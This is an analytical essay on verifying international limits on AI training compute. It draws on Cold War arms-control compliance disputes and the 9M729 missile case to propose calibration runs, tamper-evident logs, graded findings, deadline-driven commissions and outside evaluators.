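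It would be safer to calculate the best utilisation that anyone could achieve with a given job and cluster, because B could not lower that figure by working badly. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. If A's analysts assumed the best achievable utilisation for every run, they would rarely miss a violation, but they would count computing time lost to breakdowns and clumsy programming as extra training. The American panel that set the seismic correction in 1977 accepted a similar bias towards false alarms.

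Several checks might also share the same mistake. Satellite images, power meters and shipping records can all confirm, perhaps independently, that B has 300,000 busy chips, but analysts would still have to multiply by the same assumed utilisation to estimate training compute. Testimony from an engineer who had worked on the run and knew how many tokens it used would be much more valuable than another chip count, because it would not depend on utilisation.

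### What counts towards the limit

Even with perfect measurements, A and B could disagree about which operations to count, and number formats are an obvious source of disagreement. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the loss of precision is acceptable for much of the arithmetic in training. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy calculations in training DeepSeek-V3, but reached only about 17% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed. If B used 8-bit numbers throughout and still reached 40% of its chips' higher peak, its 300,000 chips would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, twice as many as before.

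California's Senate Bill 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. American export rules for chips instead multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits per operation. If a treaty weighted operations by bits in the same way, B's 8-bit run would count as 1.04 × 10²⁷, the same as the 16-bit run. Negotiators could defend either rule, but they would have to choose one before the first dispute.

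The number of operations also depends on whether analysts count those the training requires or those the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they repeat the whole prediction step, the chips perform about eight operations per active parameter and token instead of six. B's chips would then have performed 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, although the training required only the 0.9 × 10²⁷ that B declared, so both states' figures would be correct. Baker and colleagues discuss how to account for such duplicated operations, but a treaty would still have to specify whether to count them.

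Counting only the active parameters matters even more. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one-eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so an analyst who applied the formula to all of them would get a total about 18 times too high.

Developers can also divide the work among many sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Sixty such clusters would have as many chips as B's single site. If each cluster trained its own copy of a model and they combined their results only occasionally, B could argue that it had done sixty small runs, while A would count one large run. A treaty could avoid this by counting everything that contributed to the finished model, but inspectors would then have to monitor fairly small data centres, many of which would have nothing to do with training such models.

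Training can continue after the main run. Developers fine-tune the finished model on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024 this stage could be very small, and DeepSeek used only about 5,000 of its 2.8 million chip-hours on it. Developers have since put much more compute into it. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the main run but acknowledge that international limits may eventually have to cover later training too. If B trained a model with 0.9 × 10²⁷ operations and added 0.3 × 10²⁷ over the following year, it would pass the limit without starting another large run.

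Senate Bill 53 handles part of this by adding the operations used in a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. This rule works less well for a model whose parameters anyone can download. If a company in a third country trained B's published model further, A and B could disagree about whether the extra operations belonged to B's total, the third country's or neither.

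Distillation raises the same question about earlier computing. A company can train a small model on a large model's answers, using a fraction of the compute it took to train the large one. B could truthfully declare a total far below the limit, and A could object that B's model got its abilities from a much larger training run somewhere else. The American agencies already allege that distillation has shortened Chinese companies' development times and lowered their costs. If a limit covered distillation, the two countries would have to agree on how much of the larger model's compute to count, and inspectors would need to know which model's answers the smaller one was trained on.

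## What decided the disputes

The outcome of the imagined dispute between A and B could depend on a measurement, on wording, or on records that only B holds. Each of these caused trouble in at least one of the five Cold War disputes.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Nuclear test yields | Yellow rain | Sverdlovsk | SS-25 missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | New early-warning radars only on the border, facing outward | No test above 150 kilotons | No toxin weapons | No biological weapons | One new missile type; otherwise within 5% of an old one |
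| What was ambiguous | Purpose | Measurement | Fact: whether attacks happened | Fact: how people caught anthrax | Wording and measurement: no agreed baseline |
| Who held the decisive evidence | Soviet planners, though the site was visible | Soviet testers, who knew the true yields | Anyone with samples and a microscope | Soviet officials, pathologists and victims' families | Soviet engineers |
| First American finding | Almost certain violation | Likely violation | Toxin attacks | Probable illegal weapons work | Probable violation |
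| What later proved true | A violation, for early warning | Very probably compliance | Bee droppings; no confirmed toxin attack | A leak from an illegal weapons programme | Still unknown, probably a violation |
| How long it took | 6 years | About 14 years | 2 years for the bees; charge never withdrawn | 12 to 14 years | Never resolved |
| What settled it | Soviet admission | Better correction, then calibration | Microscopes and repeat interviews | Access to the city | A new treaty replaced the rule |

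The United States made a charge in all five cases, and the Soviet government denied every one. Two charges were right, two were very probably false alarms, and nobody can check the fifth from public evidence. These are famous disputes, not a random sample, so they are a poor guide to how often American charges were right in general. But Soviet denials were clearly very weak evidence, because the government issued them whether the charge was true or false.

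### Instruments, access and political change

The facts often became clear years before the governments stopped arguing. American specialists had good grounds for calling the radar a breach by the end of 1983, but the Soviet government admitted it only in 1989. Seismologists published yield estimates close to 150 kilotons in 1984, but the charge of "likely" violations lasted until 1990.

New instruments helped less than one might expect. The most useful instrument in the yellow rain dispute was an ordinary microscope. In the dispute over nuclear tests, analysts needed a better correction more than better seismometers, and they already had evidence for one in 1977.

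Access mattered more, but its value depended on who chose the evidence. The Soviet physicians who visited the United States in 1988 presented real autopsy data in support of a false conclusion. Four years later, Meselson's team found graves, families and a diary in Sverdlovsk that nobody had prepared for them. The 1987 visit to Krasnoyarsk added almost no evidence about the breach but greatly weakened the theory that the radar was meant for battle management. In the dispute over nuclear tests, access came late and mostly confirmed what distant stations had already indicated.

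Political change largely determined when investigators gained access and when a government conceded. Podvig and Woolf conclude that whether a charge can be resolved often depends more on politics than on technical questions, and above all on whether both countries still see arms control as a way to deal with their security concerns. The end of the radar dispute fits this conclusion. Stefanovich (2020), in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, argues from a Russian perspective that the Soviet Union gave up the radar partly to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, since an American withdrawal would have cleared the way for Reagan's missile defence. Politics had much less influence on what investigators found once they had access. The Soviet collapse opened Sverdlovsk to Meselson's team, but it did not change the fact that the victims had been downwind of Compound 19.

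Krass observed in 1985 that a technical problem stays solved once it is solved, while détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. That is a good reason to exchange calibration data while relations are friendly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to exchange test yields but did so only in 1988, after most of the accusations the exchange might have prevented.

### Bias and deceit

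The Soviet government gave false explanations for the radar and the anthrax outbreak. Neither persuaded the American government, although the anthrax explanation persuaded some American scientists. The two false alarms came mainly from American mistakes. In one case the seismic correction was too small, and in the other interviewers assumed that attacks had happened. Soviet secrecy contributed to the seismic mistake, since only the Soviet government knew the true yields of its tests.

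In the two cases where the charge was right, the pieces of evidence were largely independent. In the two false alarms, a single mistake could distort nearly all of them. Suppose an official starts with even odds and has three clues, each three times as likely to appear if the other side cheated as if it complied. If the clues are independent, the odds of cheating become

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%

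If all three depend on one source, so that the second and third add nothing, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. An official who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even with no wish to deceive.

Some officials also had reasons to want a particular answer. In the dispute over nuclear tests, van der Vink and Paine see a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether limits could be verified also opposed further limits. In 1987 members of Congress proposed installing 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected this while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing data from such stations with CORRTEX measurements "would serve no practical purpose", and also complained that there was too little data to support the accuracy claimed for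 seismic methods. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a complete test ban, but the administration's contradictory statements are in the published record of the hearing.

The Soviet side may have had a similar motive. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons scientists welcomed on-site measurement because it diverted domestic pressure to end testing.

The other American charges also served purposes beyond the treaties. Haig's advisers wanted "maximum impact" from yellow rain. Podvig and Woolf note that the radar helped the administration answer critics of its own missile defence programme. The SS-25 helped it justify leaving limits that stood in the way of a second new American missile. But political usefulness is a poor guide to a charge's truth, since the radar charge was correct and at least as useful as the one about yellow rain.

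### Who decides what is adequate

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that judging whether a rival is cooperating is a political problem that better technology will not remove. Part of the difficulty is that rival states have to judge one another with no authority above them. People make it worse by using arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want. In her account, states agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the treaty and believe that workable checks will not be too burdensome. Opponents of a treaty can exploit the real difficulties to block it.

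In the early 1963 talks on a complete test ban, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley, who draws on Gallagher's work, points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections.

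The 150-kiloton limit was also a political choice. According to van der Vink and Paine, the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow in 1974, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after learning overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could easily have monitored any of the three limits. The Reagan administration later rejected the factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates that Nixon and Ford had accepted, even though seismologists could by then estimate yields more precisely.

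When the George H. W. Bush administration sent the treaty to the Senate in 1990, it said it would consider further limits on testing only after an unspecified period of implementation. The new protocol's better verification helped win the Senate's approval, but it probably also helped that ratification no longer seemed likely to lead quickly to a complete ban.

Gallagher's argument explains much less about the findings themselves. A government can choose how much uncertainty to tolerate, but that choice doesn't change whether a bomb released 120 kilotons or 300. Daley accepts that instruments have detection limits and measurable rates of false alarms, which restrict what anyone can reasonably claim. Adequacy was hardly an issue at Krasnoyarsk, where American satellites had found the radar years before it could operate. The dispute there was about what the radar was for and how to respond.

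### When the test is also in dispute

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, but others who built detectors found nothing. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, the British sociologist Harry Collins wrote that physicists needed a good detector to find the right result, but had to know the right result to tell whether a detector was good. He called this circle the "experimenter's regress" and argued that experiments alone cannot break it, so scientists settle what is true and who is competent at the same time, partly on social grounds.

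In the yellow rain dispute, each side judged the laboratories partly by whether they had found what that side expected. Those who believed the charge thought the negative results from the Army and Porton Down suggested that the toxins had decayed. Doubters suspected that contamination explained the positive results from Minnesota.

The dispute over yields began with a similar circle, because analysts needed the right correction to calculate the yields and needed known yields to find the right correction. Calibration is the usual way to break such a circle, but Collins objected that calibrating an instrument with an artificial signal helps only if everyone agrees that the signal resembles the real thing. His objection was weak at Shagan River because the 1988 joint experiment took place at the same site as the disputed tests. Arrival times, surface waves and estimates of Soviet warhead yields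 had also supported a larger correction, and any of them could have contradicted it. The objection is much stronger for the recent allegations of very small, muffled tests, because there is no agreed example to calibrate against.

Collins's critics have made a similar point about Weber. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, argued in 1994 that physicists had ordinary, good reasons to reject Weber's results. For example, Weber had found matching signals in data from two laboratories, but the recordings were made about four hours apart.

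Investigators can also avoid the regress by asking an easier question. Nobody knew which laboratory to trust to measure a few parts per million of toxin, but both sides accepted what could be seen under a microscope. After British scientists found pollen, American officials accepted that it was there and proposed a new theory of the weapon, which other scientists could test.

### Did demands for proof protect cheats?

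Some officials believed sceptics were giving cheats time and cover. Feith made this argument about yellow rain, and Perle accused Carter's officials of resolving their concerns by accepting violations. An essay on the website New Paradigms Forum describes how officials who want to keep a negotiation going can have an incentive to know less about violations. It cites a warning about the politics of verification from David Kay, a former chief United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq.

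The Krasnoyarsk case gives this view little support. Even prominent defenders of the ABM Treaty agreed that the radar violated it, and Soviet bargaining caused the delay. Sceptics did resist the claim that the radar would manage a nationwide defence, and they were right to do so.

The argument is stronger on Sverdlovsk. Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account, while the weapons programme behind the accident was still running. He seems to have applied a lower standard of proof to that account than to Haig's allegation. Innocent explanations should require proof too, especially when the accused government controls the records.

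It is less clear that his doubts protected the programme. The Convention gave the American government no right to inspections, and Soviet officials deceived even the inspectors they admitted after Pasechnik's defection. If scientists had accepted the American account sooner, they could have added public pressure, but they could not have got inspectors into Compound 19.

The false charge about yellow rain probably weakened the anthrax charge, because it gave people reason to doubt the same agencies. A government that makes weak charges as a precaution may find it harder to get others to take a strong one seriously.

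### A later check: the 9M729 missile

Explanations drawn from five cases will fit those cases, so a later dispute is a fairer test. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range capability of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles of the same range on ships or aircraft. In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The department did not name the missile or describe its evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

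American officials had been raising the matter privately since 2013, and they eventually gave Russia the mobile launcher's designation, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. They told the public much less because they wanted to protect their intelligence sources, as the Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?* explains. In late 2017 they made public the missile's Russian name, 9M729.

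Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the charge in November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, he said that Russia had used this rule as cover. It first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could look legal, but together they produced a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Coats published no measurements, so outsiders could not check his account. He also revealed little about how the United States knew, so it is hard to see why the public had to wait four years for this outline.

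The secrecy made it harder for Washington to persuade its NATO allies of the charge. Some European governments did not at first find the evidence compelling, and persuading the allies took more than three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The INF Treaty*. On 27 November 2018 two Dutch ministers told their parliament that the Netherlands could independently confirm the missile's existence and its illegal range, in a letter in the Dutch government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018). A week later NATO foreign ministers jointly declared a violation. The Dutch statement is stronger evidence than the joint declaration, because a joint declaration can rest on one country's intelligence, but the Dutch ministers did not say what intelligence they had.

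The Dutch letter says Russia denied the missile's existence until 2017, then admitted it existed but said it was legal. According to Interfax's *Russia stayed committed to INF Treaty, never tested 9M729 on forbidden range*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov later said Russia had "never denied" the missile's existence and had neither designed nor tested it for a forbidden range. He had earlier said it flew less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range. A short test flight could not prove that the missile complied, because the treaty limited how far a missile was capable of flying.

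Russia also complained that American target missiles for defence tests resembled banned missiles, that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Coats dismissed such complaints as false counter-accusations. Stefanovich replies that Russia had raised the first two long before 2014, in 1999 and the early 2000s. Soon after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk-41-type launcher. This strengthened the third complaint but did not prove that the launchers in Romania could have done the same without changes.

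The treaty's Special Verification Commission existed to handle such arguments. Either side could call a meeting (Reif, 2016, *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*), but none took place between 2003 and 2016. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) says there was "simply nothing to talk about" after 2003. That may have been the view in Washington, but Russia's complaints about targets and drones were still open. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American arms control negotiator, said in an interview quoted in RFE/RL's *U.S. Calls For Meeting With Russia Over Missile Treaty Dispute* that a meeting had little prospect of success while Russia denied that the missile existed. The commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving anything.

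Deep Cuts' *Saving the INF Treaty* (2015) called it regrettable that neither side had turned to the commission earlier, since the commission allowed inspectors to examine hardware up close. But inspectors cannot tell how far a missile flies by looking at it. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States did the same for the launchers in Romania. American officials refused, saying that an inspection could not confirm the range and that Russia had to destroy the missiles. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* suggested that an inspection might at least have let Russia claim a misunderstanding and return to compliance without losing face, but said it was more likely that Russia had no intention of returning.

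By then President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

The strongest public evidence came from the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cited a Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and a military source who said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October. Ukraine had an interest in publicising these claims, but Reuters also reviewed images of debris marked "9M729" from a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, found the parts consistent with what he expected of the missile. The debris makes the American charge considerably more likely, but it does not prove what the missile could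 do in 2014, because Russia could have extended its range after 2019.

As in the Cold War cases, Russia's denial was little help in judging the charge. The American and Dutch governments reached their conclusion without inspecting the missile, so the finding did not require access. The finding did not save the treaty, which supports Podvig and Woolf's emphasis on political interest. In 1989 Gorbachev could expect a strategic arms treaty in return for destroying the radar, and he still had the ABM Treaty to protect. In early 2019 Russia had much less to gain, because even if it had destroyed every 9M729, Trump would still have objected that the treaty left out China.

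Russia may not have wanted the treaty either. President Vladimir Putin called it outdated in 2007, according to the Dutch letter. Krepon writes on Arms Control Wonk that the Russian General Staff may have wanted back the missiles that Gorbachev had given away, though he calls this speculation.

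## Procedures for settling disputed findings about AI

Some Cold War disputes dragged on even though both governments wanted to keep the treaty, partly because they had not agreed how to measure, record or discuss the evidence. The United States and China could agree on much of this before either accuses the other of breaking a limit on AI, although no procedure can keep a government in a treaty it no longer wants.

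### Calibration runs and preserved records

Two governments that limited training compute could start with joint calibration runs, much as the 1988 joint experiment did for nuclear tests. Suppose inspectors from country A bring a training job of exactly 10²⁴ operations to country B and run it on 30,000 of the chips in dispute, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If utilisation is 40%, the job takes

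10²⁴ / (30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40) ≈ 83,000 seconds

or about 23 hours. At 30% it takes about 31 hours, so the inspectors can work out the utilisation with a clock. Suppose this cuts A's uncertainty about utilisation from 25% to 8%, while the number of chips remains uncertain by 10% and the length of a run by 5%. The uncertainty in A's estimate of a whole run then falls from 27% to

√(10² + 5² + 8²) ≈ 14%

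Running a test job on B's chips would give A a calibration measurement, which American analysts did not have from the Soviet test site when they chose their seismic correction in 1977. However, B could deliberately run the job slowly, and even an honest result would soon be out of date. A's engineers would therefore need to run the same job on their own chips of the same type, and both sides would have to repeat the exercise regularly.

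Daley argues that joint testing should begin before governments settle into negotiating positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short testing cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones, which would not require a treaty.

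The laboratories in the yellow rain dispute had no common rules for testing, poor records of who had handled the samples and, eventually, no samples left to test again. An AI agreement could protect the log of jobs that each data centre would keep for compute accounting. The log would stay at the data centre, which would send the other country a cryptographic fingerprint as it wrote each entry. This short string of characters would no longer match if anyone altered the log. In a dispute, inspectors would choose stretches of the log, and two teams would separately rerun the jobs recorded there. They would also rerun some control jobs known to be legal, without knowing which these were, to show how often their methods raised false alarms.

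The teams would not need to repeat everything. If B had falsified 5% of the stretches, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones would all be genuine is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the teams would have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one false stretch. They would also need to agree beforehand how closely the results had to match, because large training jobs rarely repeat exactly. However, the fingerprint shows only that nobody changed the log later, and B could have written a false one from the start. Repeating the work can expose false entries, but it cannot reveal a data centre that B never declared.

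### Grades and standards of proof

The Reagan administration never explained how much less certain a "likely" violation was than a "probable" one. A clearer finding would give a best estimate, a range, the chance of a violation and the assumption that most affected the result. For the imagined training run on 300,000 chips, A could report a best estimate of 1.04 × 10²⁷ operations, a 95% range of 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁷, and a 61% chance of a violation, assuming utilisation of around 40%. B's experts would then know which assumption to challenge. A also needs a separate grade for "unable to verify", so that officials cannot present the limits of their own monitoring as evidence of cheating.

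Clear grades would not protect analysts from political pressure. In *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition*, Ford (2025) describes such pressure from his time at the US State Department. In 2018, some colleagues who were sure that Iran was breaking its nuclear agreement resented his refusal to approve a finding without evidence. French and German officials wanted to save the INF Treaty, so they resisted for months a finding that Russia had broken it. These are Ford's own accounts of arguments he took part in, but they show pressure both for and against finding a violation.

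Ford adds that analysts have to decide which they fear more, false alarms or missed violations. They can keep that choice out of the estimate by setting separate standards of proof for different responses, as Tucker proposed after yellow rain. A simple rule is to respond when the probability of a violation is greater than

F / (F + M)

where F is the harm of responding to an innocent party and M is the harm of failing to respond to a guilty one. If wrongly imposing a penalty is nine times as harmful as wrongly withholding it, a government should be at least 90% sure before it imposes one. If an unnecessary private question does only a fifth as much harm as failing to ask a necessary one, a probability of 17% is enough.

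In the imagined dispute, one group of A's analysts put the chance of a violation at 61% and another put it at 24%. Under these standards, both groups should support asking B for its records, and neither should support a penalty. Tucker thought a government should voice concern or ask for an inspection only if a violation was more likely than not. That threshold seems right for a public charge but too strict for a confidential question.

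If officials leak a question, it becomes an accusation, and the difference between the two standards disappears. Responses between a question and a full penalty also help. Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending each other's market access.

### A consultative body with deadlines

The Standing Consultative Commission let the two governments ask about odd observations in private, but neither had to answer by a set date, and the commission normally met twice a year. A 100-day training run could start and finish between meetings. Daley warns that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

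A new commission could work to a timetable. For example, B might have two days to acknowledge a question and ten to supply agreed records, after which A's inspectors could visit without further negotiation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for such speed. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five international security arrangements, a member can request a "challenge inspection" that the accused state cannot refuse and that may begin within 12 hours of notification.

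Wasil and colleagues also describe the commissions for two later nuclear treaties. The START commission worked confidentially and by consensus, and the two governments resolved their disputes there or through other diplomatic channels. The commission for New START, the 2011 treaty, had similar rules but did not meet after October 2021. The United States formally charged Russia with noncompliance in January 2023, and the next month Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine. A deadline could not have made Russia attend, but it could have established a breach of procedure within weeks, whereas the United States took 15 months to make a formal charge.

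Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START scored highest, at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They recommend concentrating on how deep inspectors' access goes and on whether inspections start automatically. Their scores are weak evidence for this advice because they chose to give both features extra weight. The scores also measure how treaties were designed, not whether the treaties caught violations, and Russia stopped inspections under New START even though that treaty scored 57.

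### An outside panel

Several Cold War accusations rested on evidence that outsiders could not see. Daley proposes that a panel with security clearances, or one that both governments trust, should examine sensitive evidence. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and their range of uncertainty. Such a panel might have revealed much sooner that government laboratories were finding no toxins in yellow rain samples. It might also have helped with the 9M729 missile, since NATO took more than four years to jointly declare a violation after the United States made its charge public in 2014.

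METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 worked similarly, since METR saw confidential records and could say publicly whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. But METR and Anthropic are not rival powers, and Daley concedes that a panel cannot reassure governments that distrust its members, its handling of secrets or its way of describing results. American and Chinese members might split along national lines. If the panel had to publish that split, outsiders would at least learn that the evidence had not persuaded everyone who saw it.

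A panel would also have no power to punish. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can only report a violation to its board, and the board can refer it to the UN Security Council. The United States and China could each veto any penalty there.

### Amodei's evaluators and the charge of capture

A panel of this kind starts work after an accusation, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outsiders inside AI companies before any dispute begins. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors, and control over the industry's pace. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

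*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes rules under which companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and even internal training or use, through a defined administrative process. Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.

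This would remove METR's dependence on invitations from the companies it reviews. Evaluators who were already there could also see records as staff created them, before anyone had a reason to edit them. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that defected could endanger the public.

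Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that article, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), notes that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan for rules regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to benefit themselves. Amodei had already mentioned similar accusations in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

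In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had answered that essay by asking whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The charge of capture is more convincing against some parts of the plan than others. A rule that slows the whole industry could help the leading company stay ahead, whatever its motives. Compulsory inspection would benefit a leader less obviously, since the government could block Anthropic's own models and outsiders would see its mistakes. Large companies can absorb the cost of inspections more easily than small ones, though, so any advantage depends heavily on which companies the law covers. If companies choose, pay and can dismiss their evaluators, the evaluators will also be under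 pressure to go easy on them.

Amodei's plan would not settle a dispute between states by itself. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust evaluators licensed in Washington, and Amodei combines his proposal with tighter controls on chip sales to China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a warning that other researchers draw from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China could see an AI agreement that preserved an American lead the same way.

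### Daley's cycle of access and doubt

All these procedures give somebody access to secrets, and Daley thinks this could make agreement harder. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would get a warning of what the other is building.

To check a declared run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what data passes between them. The answers would also help a rival work out how quickly the country could mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks were and how a company organised its most valuable work. By combining a series of simple compliance reports with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, analysts might reconstruct a laboratory's schedule. They could also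 reanalyse the stored data years later with better AI systems.

A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians and officials whose support the agreement needs can then use the doubt to demand stricter verification. Some will have found a real weakness, while others will want to kill the agreement. Daley's example is the muffling of nuclear tests, a real technique, but one for which opponents of a complete test ban could emphasise the assumptions that made it look easiest. Stricter verification requires more access, which renews the fear of spying, so better monitoring technology can make agreement harder.

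Concerns about secrecy have hindered arms control verification. American and Soviet officials never agreed which missile-test data had to stay readable, partly because the Americans did not want to reveal what they could already intercept. Fears for commercial secrets contributed to the American rejection of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. But accepting some access can make it easier to accept more. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. They even agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

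Daley's first remedy is what he calls "filterability". Inspectors' equipment and procedures should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, so that protecting secrets does not depend only on inspectors' promises to ignore them. The inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Before anyone relied on such a system, specialists would try to extract secrets from it by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data.

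*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a simple method that inspectors used under the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, which caused little disruption to the inspected side.

Researchers have not yet produced anything as reliable for large AI data centres. Daley cites work that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he accepts that this work does not show whether a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Filterability cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

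The limits Daley wants on how long inspectors retain data may conflict with keeping evidence for later disputes, which might depend on records from a training run two years earlier. The inspected country could ease this conflict by storing the logs itself and giving its rival only digital fingerprints of them.

His second remedy is to test doubts before acting on them. The two sides would agree on "threat models" describing what a cheating party might have and do, such as how many chips it could hide and how it might divide a run among several sites. Specialists would then try out those methods, disclose who funded them, report ranges of uncertainty and have an independent team repeat the work. A jointly trusted panel could keep the most sensitive methods secret so that the results did not teach others how to cheat. Anyone demanding more access would have to base the demand on such tests.

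The dispute over nuclear tests suggests that technical findings will not restrain officials who are free to ignore them. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study did not stop the administration from repeating its charge of "likely" violations. An agreement would therefore have to state in advance which test results would justify a new right of inspection. Daley expects his remedies only to slow the cycle.

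### Does the nuclear analogy hold?

Many researchers doubt that nuclear arms control is a good guide to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use it as a guide and summarised the critics' objections. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, experts disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly. Hatz answers that these differences can be instructive, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the history, but negotiators still have to know which procedures would work.

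Two of the earlier studies were fairly hopeful. Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no harder than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control. In Baker's review, the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors did fail, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Wasil and colleagues reached a similar view of verification in 2024. They noted that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies had inspection powers while the Biological Weapons Convention provided none, and warned that an AI agreement would have to adapt quickly to new technology.

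The record of success that Baker describes is less reassuring than it sounds, because undiscovered violations are not counted as failures. National intelligence also contributed to that record, and it is how the American and Dutch governments identified the 9M729. Baker's conclusion also depends on researchers developing secure, affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and on governments building a limited first system that they could expand quickly. Neither task was complete by December 2026.

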